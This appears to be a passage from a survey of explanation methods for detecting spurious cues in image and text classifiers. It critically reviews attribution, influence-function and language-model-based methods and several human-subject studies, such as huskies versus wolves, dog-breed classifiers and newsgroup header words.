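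Using more altered copies improved LIME up to a point. On BERT, precision for the ordered pair in IMDB reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. Replacing a switched-off word with the placeholder for an unknown word usually worked better than deleting it, although Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as using deletion. For the token in context in SST-2, precision was 0.88 with the placeholder and 0.63 with deletion.

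These figures come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods mean little. The protocol also lacks a false-alarm test like the one that Adebayo and colleagues ran on images. It scores methods only on classifiers that use the cue and texts that contain it, so a method that highlighted any strange-looking token, whether or not the classifier used it, would have earned a perfect score. Explaining the ordinary texts that contained one harmless token would have revealed this flaw.

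Invented tokens may also be easier to find than ordinary words. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) used ordinary words as cues. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review with the word "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. They then compared each word's nearest neighbours in the classifier's internal representation before and after training. The neighbours of "movie" changed from words like "film" and "picture" to words like "disappointing" and "flawed".

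Their score for this shift, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 67.4 for "movie" and 0.03 for "film", a word they had not manipulated. After training on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored 0.09. However, the score requires a second classifier, trained on data without the cue, to judge how positive or negative the neighbours are. A developer who had such data could compare the two classifiers directly.

### Ratings in film reviews

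Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested explanations on a cue that nobody had planted, the film ratings in IMDB reviews. For each of 100 test reviews, they checked whether the five words listed by an explanation method included a number from 1 to 10.

They also proposed a hybrid of attribution and training-point ranking. It first ranks the training reviews by their influence on the prediction, or by their similarity to the test review inside the classifier. It then finds the most important word in each review from the top and bottom 10% of that ranking, and finally lists the words that turn up most often. One variant replaces the last two steps with a logistic regression that learns which words separate the most influential reviews from the least influential.

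| Method | Reviews for which it listed a rating |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Training-point ranking alone | 0% |
| Gradient | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Hybrid, similarity and integrated gradients | 53% |
| Hybrid, similarity and gradient | 84% |
| Hybrid, influence and gradient | 98% |
| Hybrid, influence and regression | 48% |
| Hybrid, similarity and regression | 99% |

The best hybrids almost always listed a rating, but others did worse than a plain attribution, and it isn't possible to tell in advance from the methods alone which combination will work. Each list draws on about 1,000 of the 5,000 training reviews, so many test reviews may produce nearly the same list. If so, the 98% describes the classifier in general more than it explains individual predictions.

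The lower figures for plain attributions are not necessarily failures, because a faithful explanation could leave the rating out of its top five. Deleting the rating seldom changed the prediction, so the prose may have mattered more in many reviews. Bastings and colleagues add that the gradient methods in this work used the averaging that did badly on BERT. They blame that averaging for an earlier result, in which Pezeshkpour and colleagues found planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time.

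### Important words are mostly legitimate

Developers who do not know the cue have to pick out the spurious words from a list of important ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, measured how rare spurious words are in such a list. They ranked words by the weight BERT's attention gave them across a dataset, and asked three people to judge whether each word really determined the sentiment. Of the top 50 words for SST-2, the judges considered only one spurious. The rest were words like "terrific" and "heartfelt".

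Two further filters raised the share. The first keeps words that matter in one dataset but not in another for the same task, because "great" should help classify any kind of review and "Spielberg" only film reviews. The second replaces each remaining word with synonyms and keeps the word if accuracy changes. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

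| Dataset | Top 50 by attention | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The judges knew which words ought to matter but not which ones the classifier used, so the table shows how well the filters agree with human opinion. Wang and colleagues also tested a known cue, using biographies of surgeons and physicians. Earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians, so words such as "she" predicted the profession. Six of the top ten words on the filtered list were gendered titles or pronouns. Since nobody had to supply a list of gendered words, this is good evidence that the filters can surface a cue made of single words.

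### Why highlighting fails for word overlap

Some cues, such as the word overlap that misleads classifiers in natural language inference, are not individual words. In the test set HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a perfectly faithful attribution might highlight the whole hypothesis. A reader would learn that all of the hypothesis's words mattered, but not that they mattered because they also occur in the premise.

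Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tried training-point ranking instead. Their score for training example i is:

influence(i) = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L(test) is the classifier's loss on the test input, calculated as if its prediction were correct, and L(i) is its loss on the training example. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the classifier's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means removing the example from training should make the classifier less confident in this prediction.

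The formula is exact only for models simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples with the highest scores lowered the classifier's confidence by 11.6 percentage points on natural language inference, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1. The ranking therefore identifies examples that matter, but it was slow, taking about ten minutes for one test input with 10,000 training examples.

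For a HANS pair about a manager and a secretary, the premise and hypothesis in each influential training pair shared most of their words, as in "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", though the pairs had nothing to do with offices. A reader could notice this overlap without any highlighting.

Han and colleagues quantified this impression by plotting each training pair's influence against its word overlap and fitting a quadratic curve. A large positive coefficient means that overlap is highest among the most influential pairs, whether they support or oppose the prediction. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for ordinary ones. Adding "not" to the hypothesis of some HANS pairs reduced the coefficient for overlap from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and raised the one for negation from −0.0011 to 0.0003. Han and colleagues interpret this as competition between the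 two cues.

Han and colleagues also found that the coefficient was practically the same whether the classifier had answered that the premise implied the hypothesis or that it did not, which makes the measure harder to interpret. They infer that the classifier recognised the overlap in both cases. But the ranking may simply favour training pairs that resemble the test pair, and every HANS pair has complete overlap. Han and colleagues warn that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the classifier used it.

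The hybrid methods reduce the guesswork. In training pairs, unlike in HANS, the hypothesis usually contains some words that the premise lacks, so an attribution that picks out only the shared words reveals the pattern. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this on HANS pairs that a classifier had wrongly labelled as implications. With the best hybrid, which combined similarity with integrated gradients, the top word in the influential training pair was a shared one in 80.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for random words. That hybrid had scored only 53% on the film ratings. The combination of influence and gradient had scored 98% on the film ratings but scored 37.9% on HANS.

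Training-point ranking also led them to the phrasing cue in yes/no questions. For a question that asked whether veterinary science was the same as veterinary medicine, the most influential training example asked whether one kind of basil was the same as another. When they reworded such questions to ask whether the two things were different, every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did. In the hate-speech data, however, they saw nothing wrong in the influential tweets, and attributions revealed the cues. Ranking examples is useful for cues in the form of a whole text, but highlighting is better for single-word cues.

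### UNMASK: from a suspected pattern to an edited text

All of these methods leave a person to recognise the pattern. The UNMASK method, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, hands that job to a language model and then tests its suggestions on the classifier:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any text, for example "the hypothesis contains a word from this list of negations".
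2. **Clean up.** Software removes duplicates, and language models check and repair the code.
3. **Test the data.** Fisher's exact test measures whether each pattern goes with a label more often than chance would allow. A pattern has to pass on two separate parts of the data, and the ten best go forward.
4. **Screen the classifier.** A two-proportion test checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
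5. **Verify by editing.** GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning that determines the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model confirms the label. UNMASK then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

The two-proportion test in step 4 uses this statistic:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

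Here r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the classifier gives the label with and without the pattern, r is the rate in both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Suppose that 400 sentence pairs contain a negation but are not contradictions, and the classifier labels 60 of them (15%) as contradictions. Among 400 pairs without a negation, it gives that label to 32 (8%). Then z is 3.1. A value at least this high would occur by chance about once in a thousand times, and the pattern passes the test.

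A pattern could pass this screen because of something else that tends to occur with it, so step 5 is needed. That step requires the average fall in probability to be statistically significant and more than 3 percentage points.

| Stage | Inference (MNLI) | Toxicity (CivilComments) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| Left after cleaning up | 172 | 223 |
| Selected by the data test | 10 | 10 |
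| Passed the screen (BERT) | 10 | 10 |
| Verified by editing (BERT) | 9 | 10 |

The screen removed nothing in either task, so only the edits separated patterns in the data from patterns that the classifier used. On BERT, removing word overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points, depending on the pattern's definition of overlap. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 8 points.

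The pattern that failed, a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, had the strongest statistical link to its label of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a classifier exploits it. This is true in general, but their example is weak support because the result is better described as inconclusive. The test had only 27 edited pairs, and the average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed.

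The edits are fairly reliable. A reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 kept the right label and 98 removed the pattern. The size of an effect is less certain. The language model removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, which exaggerates the effect of each. It could also pass the code's check without really removing the cue, which understates the effect. In an edit that the paper presents as a success, the model replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code counted the negation as gone because "cannot" is missing from its list of negation words.

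UNMASK shows that a classifier uses a pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious. In the toxicity data, the largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot", which are often what makes a comment toxic. Six other patterns consisted of words for social groups, which are much clearer cases of spurious cues. They covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female".

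On IMDB, all ten patterns that UNMASK selected were words of praise or criticism, so it never tested whether the classifier relied on the film ratings. The method cannot test cues of topic or style that no one can write as a line of code.

### Reasons that language models write themselves

A large language model can label a text and write a reason for the label. In that reason, the model can directly name word overlap or the form of a question, which highlighting cannot do. But the reason is also generated text, and the model can write a plausible one that omits the cue. If a model labels a review positive only because it ends in "9/10", a reason that cites good acting is unfaithful.

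Experimenters could test the reasons a model gives for its labels by removing a cue, such as a rating, from each text. Among texts whose label changes, they would count how many of the original reasons mention the cue. They would also need texts whose label stays the same. A model that mentioned every rating in a text would get a perfect score on the first set, and only the second would show that its reasons don't distinguish ratings that affected the label from ratings that didn't.

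## Experiments in which people judge an image classifier from its explanations

Colin and colleagues also used huskies and wolves, but included the comparison groups that the 2016 study lacked. They asked participants to predict the classifier's answers to new photographs instead of asking whether they trusted it. Someone who has worked out that the classifier relies on snow should be able to predict that it will label a husky on a ski slope a wolf.

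### Huskies and wolves with comparison groups

Colin and colleagues biased an Inception network, the type used in the original study, so that it classified the animals by background (snow or grass). They recruited 242 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and each took part in one of eight conditions. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new ones. Explanations appeared only in the study phase, so participants could not use a heatmap to work out an answer during the test. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so a participant who just named the animal would score about 50%.

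Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method. A baseline group saw no explanations. A control group saw heatmaps that marked whatever catches the eye in a photograph, without reference to the classifier.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no explanation | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Control, uninformative heatmap | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
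| Gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from one of the network's late layers, helped most. Besides Grad-CAM, only SmoothGrad and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes) beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

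The utility score in the last column compares participants who had explanations with participants who did not:

utility(K) = P(ψ_K(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ₀(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer to a new photograph x, and ψ_K(x) is the prediction of a participant who has studied K photographs with explanations. ψ₀(x) is the prediction of a participant who studied the same photographs without explanations. The overall score combines the three sessions. Participants with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5% and the baseline group averaged 61.6%, a ratio of 1.34.

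The highest possible value of such a ratio depends on the baseline. Perfect prediction would have scored 1.62 on the huskies and wolves, but only 1.33 in a second task with leaves, where the baseline group averaged 75%. The best score on the leaves, 1.13, therefore understates the improvement, which closed about 40% of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction. Grad-CAM closed 54% of the gap on the huskies and wolves.

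Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is thin, because the control group did only 3 percentage points worse than the baseline on the huskies and slightly better on the leaves. The control group is better evidence that the gains did not come simply from having a heatmap to look at, since participants shown an uninformative one gained nothing.

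The baseline group's results also suggest that a longer look might not have been enough to reveal the cue. These participants studied 15 photographs, half of them with wrong answers, and were still right only 63% of the time in the last session, so most of them evidently had not found the rule. Unlike the students in the 2016 study, they were not chosen for having any training in machine learning.

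### Why the heatmaps did not help with foxes

A third task used the same procedure with a standard network trained on ImageNet and two classes it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. The network had misclassified half of the photographs. The baseline group, which saw no explanations, correctly predicted 60% of the network's answers, and the Grad-CAM group predicted 54%. No explanation method did significantly better than the baseline.

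Colin and colleagues found that the heatmaps' scores on deletion tests did not predict how useful they were to people, and that a measure of their visual complexity did not explain the failure either. A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A viewer can easily see the difference when a heatmap marks snow in one picture and grass in another, but when it marks the ears of two similar foxes, the viewer still doesn't know what to look for. This explanation is convincing, though it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

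*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* found that heatmaps helped slightly in a task of the same type. Its 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could consult 12 similar training photographs, with or without heatmaps. Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045).

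Participants had most trouble predicting the network's errors, which a developer looking for a spurious cue needs to foresee. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

The heatmaps also changed which features participants thought the network was sensitive to. Parts of the animal and its equipment made up 83.9% of the features listed by people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of those listed by people who didn't, who mentioned the background and colour more often. Nobody had established what this network relied on, so the people who saw heatmaps may have been right. But a heatmap that outlines a horse could also draw attention away from a cue such as brightness, which has no outline.

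### Dogs on the wrong backgrounds

A person can predict a classifier's answers without objecting to how it reaches them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which came before their tests with tags, stripes and blurs, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked people to judge the classifier itself.

The researchers first checked that attributions could show the background cue. They pasted photographs of birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of empty skies and bamboo forests as the corresponding animal, so the background alone was enough for it to choose a label. They then used the structural similarity index to compare heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with two ideal heatmaps. The first ideal gives all the weight to the background. The second also accounts for how the same method scores the background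 when no animal is present.

| Method | First ideal | Second ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the first ideal. The other two, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad (which maps how much the gradient varies over noisy copies), almost failed that comparison but scored highest against the second ideal, where all 15 methods scored at least 0.78. The second ideal depends partly on the method's own output, so a method can match it without marking much of the background. The first comparison is therefore better evidence, and the example heatmaps are consistent with it, since most methods plainly mark the sky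 and the bamboo.

The experiment with people used a different network, which sorted dogs into ten breeds. In the flawed version's training images, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for the Great Pyrenees. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each classifier, they saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether it was ready for customers.

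| Heatmap | Normal network, median (mean) | Spurious network, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With each type of heatmap, most participants said the spurious network's highlights were not where they had expected them. Some still recommended the network, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected it less convincingly than they rejected networks with other faults. Those other networks, such as one trained on random labels, gave visibly wrong answers, and participants mostly cited the answers as their reason. The spurious network's test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its answers were presumably right and only the heatmaps showed the fault.

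Participants rated the spurious network about one and a half points lower than the normal one with gradient heatmaps and almost two points lower with SmoothGrad. A median rating of 2 is a recommendation against sale, though not an emphatic one. With integrated gradients, they rated the spurious network no lower than the normal one. The paper's abstract describes the result as a failure to identify defective models from attributions, which is correct for integrated gradients but too harsh for the other two heatmaps.

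The study had no group without heatmaps, so something other than the heatmaps may have caused the fall. Participants may have rated the classifier lower because its test photographs, such as a beagle pasted into a canyon, looked strange.

### What a warning changes

In the larger study that accompanied their 2022 tests, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants again used the five-point scale to recommend or reject a dog-breed classifier. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores, a training-point ranking or, in a control condition which the earlier study lacked, predictions alone. Some participants, chosen at random, also received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues.

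| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, not warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The figures are median recommendations. The median was against the spurious classifier only among participants who had received the warning and saw TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works for people who do not already suspect the cue.

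The asterisks complicate this conclusion. The table's caption says only that they mark statistically significant conditions, but the text describes a test of each explanation's mean rating against the control in the same condition. If the asterisks refer to that test, all three explanations significantly changed the ratings that unwarned participants gave the spurious classifier. The medians fell from 4 to 3, so the explanations made people less favourable to the classifier but did not make them reject it. The asterisks do not show whether participants rated the spurious classifier lower than the normal one, which is what a developer would want to know.

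With SmoothGrad, the spurious classifier's median was one point below the normal one's, with or without a warning. The gap was the same with TCAV, where the warning lowered the normal classifier's median from 4 to 3 and the spurious one's from 3 to 2. The warning may therefore have made participants stricter in general, lowering the spurious classifier's median below the midpoint of the scale. Participants with training-point rankings gave both classifiers a 3, so the explanation seems to have made them suspicious without helping them tell the two classifiers apart.

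Participants who were warned but saw no explanation gave the normal classifier a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale and the spurious one a 4. The warning alone evidently did not let them tell which classifier it applied to. Medians on such a short scale can hide sizeable differences or exaggerate small ones, so a one-point gap is weak evidence.

A likely reason for TCAV's advantage is that each score is labeled with the concept it measures. Someone warned about a hospital tag can look up the score for "tag". With a heatmap, they have to notice that the tag is highlighted and then decide whether the highlight is strong enough to matter.

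### Repeated backgrounds in railway pictures

A less specific warning had no visible effect in Müller and Klausing's *When more precision is worse* (2026), which showed 59 people a simulated classifier that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. Its explanation for each picture was a set of five other pictures that supposedly activated it in a similar way. The classifier was using a feature of the original picture, such as the person's distance from the tracks, if all five repeated it, and ignoring the feature if it varied.

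An instruction video explained that concept pictures could be too similar to the original, which would cast doubt on whether the classifier would recognise other images. Participants then rated, on 128 trials, how well the classifier had performed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
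| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants should have rated the classifier lower for repeating the background, which was irrelevant to danger in these pictures. On average they rated it slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The background made a difference of less than five points for 40 of the 59 participants, so the average was not the result of two opposed groups cancelling out. Of the rest, 14 preferred repeated backgrounds and five preferred varied ones.

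When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants rated the classifier higher if the background stayed the same. They may have been responding to resemblance of any kind. An earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), is consistent with this, since its participants preferred concept pictures that closely matched the original and did not distinguish useful generalisations from errors.

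The task was demanding because no single picture showed the fault. Participants had to compare six pictures, notice what they had in common, and remember that this similarity was a problem. They were also asked how well the classifier had handled the picture in front of them, which it could do well even if the background was the same in every picture. They might have answered differently if asked how it would handle a picture of a different stretch of railway.

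### Highlights on the background lower people's estimates

People can react to a misplaced highlight even when no one has warned them about it. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students a simulated classifier of cats and dogs, with explanations drawn by hand. One group saw highlights on faces, paws and other telling features, another saw them on background and nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no highlights.

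Each student reviewed 40 pictures, of which the classifier had labeled either 95% or 70% correctly. The student then predicted whether it would classify each of 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen the poor highlights expected fewer correct answers than either of the other groups, although the classifier had been just as accurate on the pictures they reviewed. They also gave significantly lower accuracy estimates than students who saw no highlights.

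Nourani and colleagues say the students underestimated the system's accuracy, which is true for pictures like the ones they had reviewed. If a real classifier relied on the background, though, a lower estimate could be more accurate for pictures with different backgrounds. The simulated classifier followed no rule, so the experiment cannot show whether the students' caution was justified.

Sensible highlights, however, did not raise the estimates above those of students who saw no highlights. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap might therefore inflate confidence less than one would fear, at least when people have already seen how the classifier handles 40 easy pictures.

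### Naming the features of an invented animal

In all these experiments, participants could draw on their own ideas about dogs, wolves or danger. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, removed that influence by inventing two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape correlate with the species in the training data. Colour added information about the species only when the legs were ambiguous.

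Because a computer drew the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how the trained network responded. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour flipped 7.1% and changing the block shape flipped 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. This network used its spurious cues alongside the proper feature, unlike a classifier that relies only on snow.

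Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50%. They worked from one of three displays:

- **Baseline.** A grid of 50 pictures sorted by how certain the network was of each animal.
- **Counterfactuals.** Rows in which a picture changes step by step until the network's answer changes.
- **Automatic concepts.** Groups of pictures with highlighted regions, extracted from the network without names.

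| Display | Overall | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Automatic concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

The figures cover 192 of the 240 participants, after the researchers excluded those whose written answers showed that they had copied text or badly misunderstood the task. Overall, the counterfactuals did not work significantly better than the simple grid, but they helped people find the colour cue, which about two in five participants missed with the grid. The counterfactuals also altered the background very slightly, which led some participants to conclude wrongly that the background mattered.

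The concept group did worse than guessing. Four-fifths of them thought the background was relevant, and only a third thought the colour was. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, but the highlights tended to cover the whole animal and so did not separate its legs, colour and shape. The errors were not entirely the participants' fault, because the five concepts they saw correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). This result doesn't contradict TCAV's relative success with dog breeds, because TCAV concepts have names and these did not.

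In their written answers, many participants reasoned that if colour were relevant, all the Peekies would be the same colour. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour cue, while those who thought in terms of likelihood did better. The mistake of expecting a cue to hold without exception probably matters well beyond invented animals. Real cues are often partial, like the source tag on the horse photographs, and a person who makes this mistake will dismiss them at the first counterexample.

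### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they set different tasks. Participants can predict a classifier's answers if they know its rule, but to reject the classifier they must also consider that rule a serious fault. Sixt and colleagues chose not to ask about deployment because people in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A middling recommendation may therefore come from someone who missed the cue or from someone who saw it and did not mind. Many of the quality testers in the 2020 study were in the second group, since most had noticed the misplaced highlights.

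The wording of the question also permitted this judgment, because "ready for customers" does not specify where the customers will take their photographs. A classifier that relies on canyons to recognize beagles would work for someone who photographs beagles only in canyons.

Visible mistakes seem to matter as much as the wording. The 2016 students saw two wrong answers in ten, and Colin and colleagues' participants saw wrong answers half the time, so both groups had heatmaps that explained errors they could already see. The quality testers saw a classifier that relied on a spurious cue but was apparently right, and they firmly rejected only the classifiers that were visibly wrong. A strange heatmap beside a correct answer lowers people's opinion of the classifier, as it did for Nourani and colleagues' students, but the effect appears to be smaller than that of an error. Developers who want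 colleagues to take a heatmap seriously would do well to show it with a photograph that the classifier gets wrong because of the cue.

Snow is also an unusually easy cue to see because it lies apart from the animal and looks nothing like grass. An animal's colour occupies the same pixels as its shape, and the difference between two foxes' ears is hard to see even when a heatmap highlights them. The husky results should not be expected to carry over to cues like these.

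Forewarning helped when it was specific and the explanation gave people a direct way to check it, as TCAV did. Some newer studies build a strong warning into the instructions. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) tells participants about the wolves and the snow before they start, then asks them to mark visual concepts that do not focus on the correct object. This suits a study of how to repair a classifier, but it measures how well people find a fault they know to look for. A developer who doesn't suspect a fault is in the same position as the unwarned participants in 2022, and no group of those participants rejected the spurious classifier.

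Training in machine learning may make people alert to spurious cues, which would have helped the students in the 2016 study. A quarter of the participants in the 2022 study had no familiarity with machine learning, and the reported medians combine their responses with those of researchers and practitioners. Colin and colleagues' participants had no special training and still learned to predict the classifier's outputs from Grad-CAM heatmaps, so people can learn a classifier's rule without expertise. They may need expertise to recognize what is wrong with the rule, but testing this would require an experiment in which trained and untrained people describe the same classifier's rule and judge whether it is sound.

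## Experiments in which people judge a text classifier from its explanations

Untrained people can recognise an unsound rule when it appears as words they can read. In the same 2016 paper as the wolf and husky study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that distinguished texts on Christianity from texts on atheism. One classifier relied on words from message headers, and the workers were good at picking the other.

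### Header words in posts about religion

The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of posts to internet discussion groups. Many of the posts still had their headers, the lines of technical information above the message. The header word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which are labeled "atheism". The blog post *LIME* (2016) reports the same pattern in the held-out posts: almost 20% contain the word, and only two of those are about Christianity. Using the word therefore improves a classifier's held-out accuracy.

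In another example from the blog post, a classifier gave a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for "atheism". In the explanation, two more header words, "Host" and "NNTP", accounted for 0.26 of that. Deleting both words lowers the probability to about 0.31, which changes the label. The original label was correct, so someone looking only for mistakes would have missed this post.

To measure how much the spurious cues hurt performance, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject as a test set that differed from the training data. They also trained a second classifier of the same type after removing by hand many of the features that would not generalise.

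| Classifier | Held-out posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful there. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in other ways too, and the cleaned classifier also lost about 20 percentage points. The 11.7-point difference between the two classifiers on the web pages is therefore a better estimate of the harm done by the removed features than the original's full 37-point loss.

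Deleting the headers would not have been enough, because without them the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters, which would not help on other texts either. A reader who doesn't know the newsgroup might also find a name harder to dismiss than "Posting", since the name could belong to a theologian.

### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each participant saw six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side, each at most six words long. Participants then chose the classifier they thought would perform better in the real world. The experimenters randomised the order of the posts and the side on which each classifier appeared.

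The experiment had four conditions, each with 100 participants. The explanations came from LIME or a greedy method, which removes the words that contribute most to the predicted class until the prediction changes. The experimenters chose the six posts either at random or with submodular pick, a rule that favours a varied and representative set.

Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, however the posts were chosen, and much better when the posts were chosen by submodular pick than at random. Anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier.

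Unlike in the wolf and husky study, general suspicion would not have led anyone to the right answer. But the experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how many people would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone. The best evidence that the content of the explanations mattered is that people chose correctly more often with LIME than with the greedy method.

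Choosing between two classifiers side by side is also easier than judging one. The participant only has to spot which list of words has less to do with religion, and cannot give a middling rating, as the quality testers in the dog-breed studies could. But a forced choice can hide the fact that neither classifier is good enough. The cleaned classifier was the right answer even though it mislabelled almost a third of the web pages.

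Ribeiro and colleagues also tested this choice with simulated users. They added ten meaningless features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then found pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those features. LIME again led to better choices than the greedy method, and submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few examples. However, the simulated user recognised every spurious feature it was shown, which real people may fail to do.

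### How submodular pick selects examples

Six random posts are an unreliable guide to what a classifier uses, because they can easily miss a cue. If "Posting" occurs in 22% of posts, the chance that none of the six contains it is 0.78⁶, or about 23%. Other header words might still appear in them.

Submodular pick starts by explaining every available post. It then gives each word j an importance:

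Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in the explanation of post i, so a word that matters in many posts gets a high score. The square root keeps the commonest words from dominating. The value of a set of posts V is its coverage:

c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, over the words j that appear in the explanation of at least one post in V

A word counts only once, however many of the chosen posts contain it. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the method repeatedly adds the post that raises coverage most. The gain from adding a given post never increases as the set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

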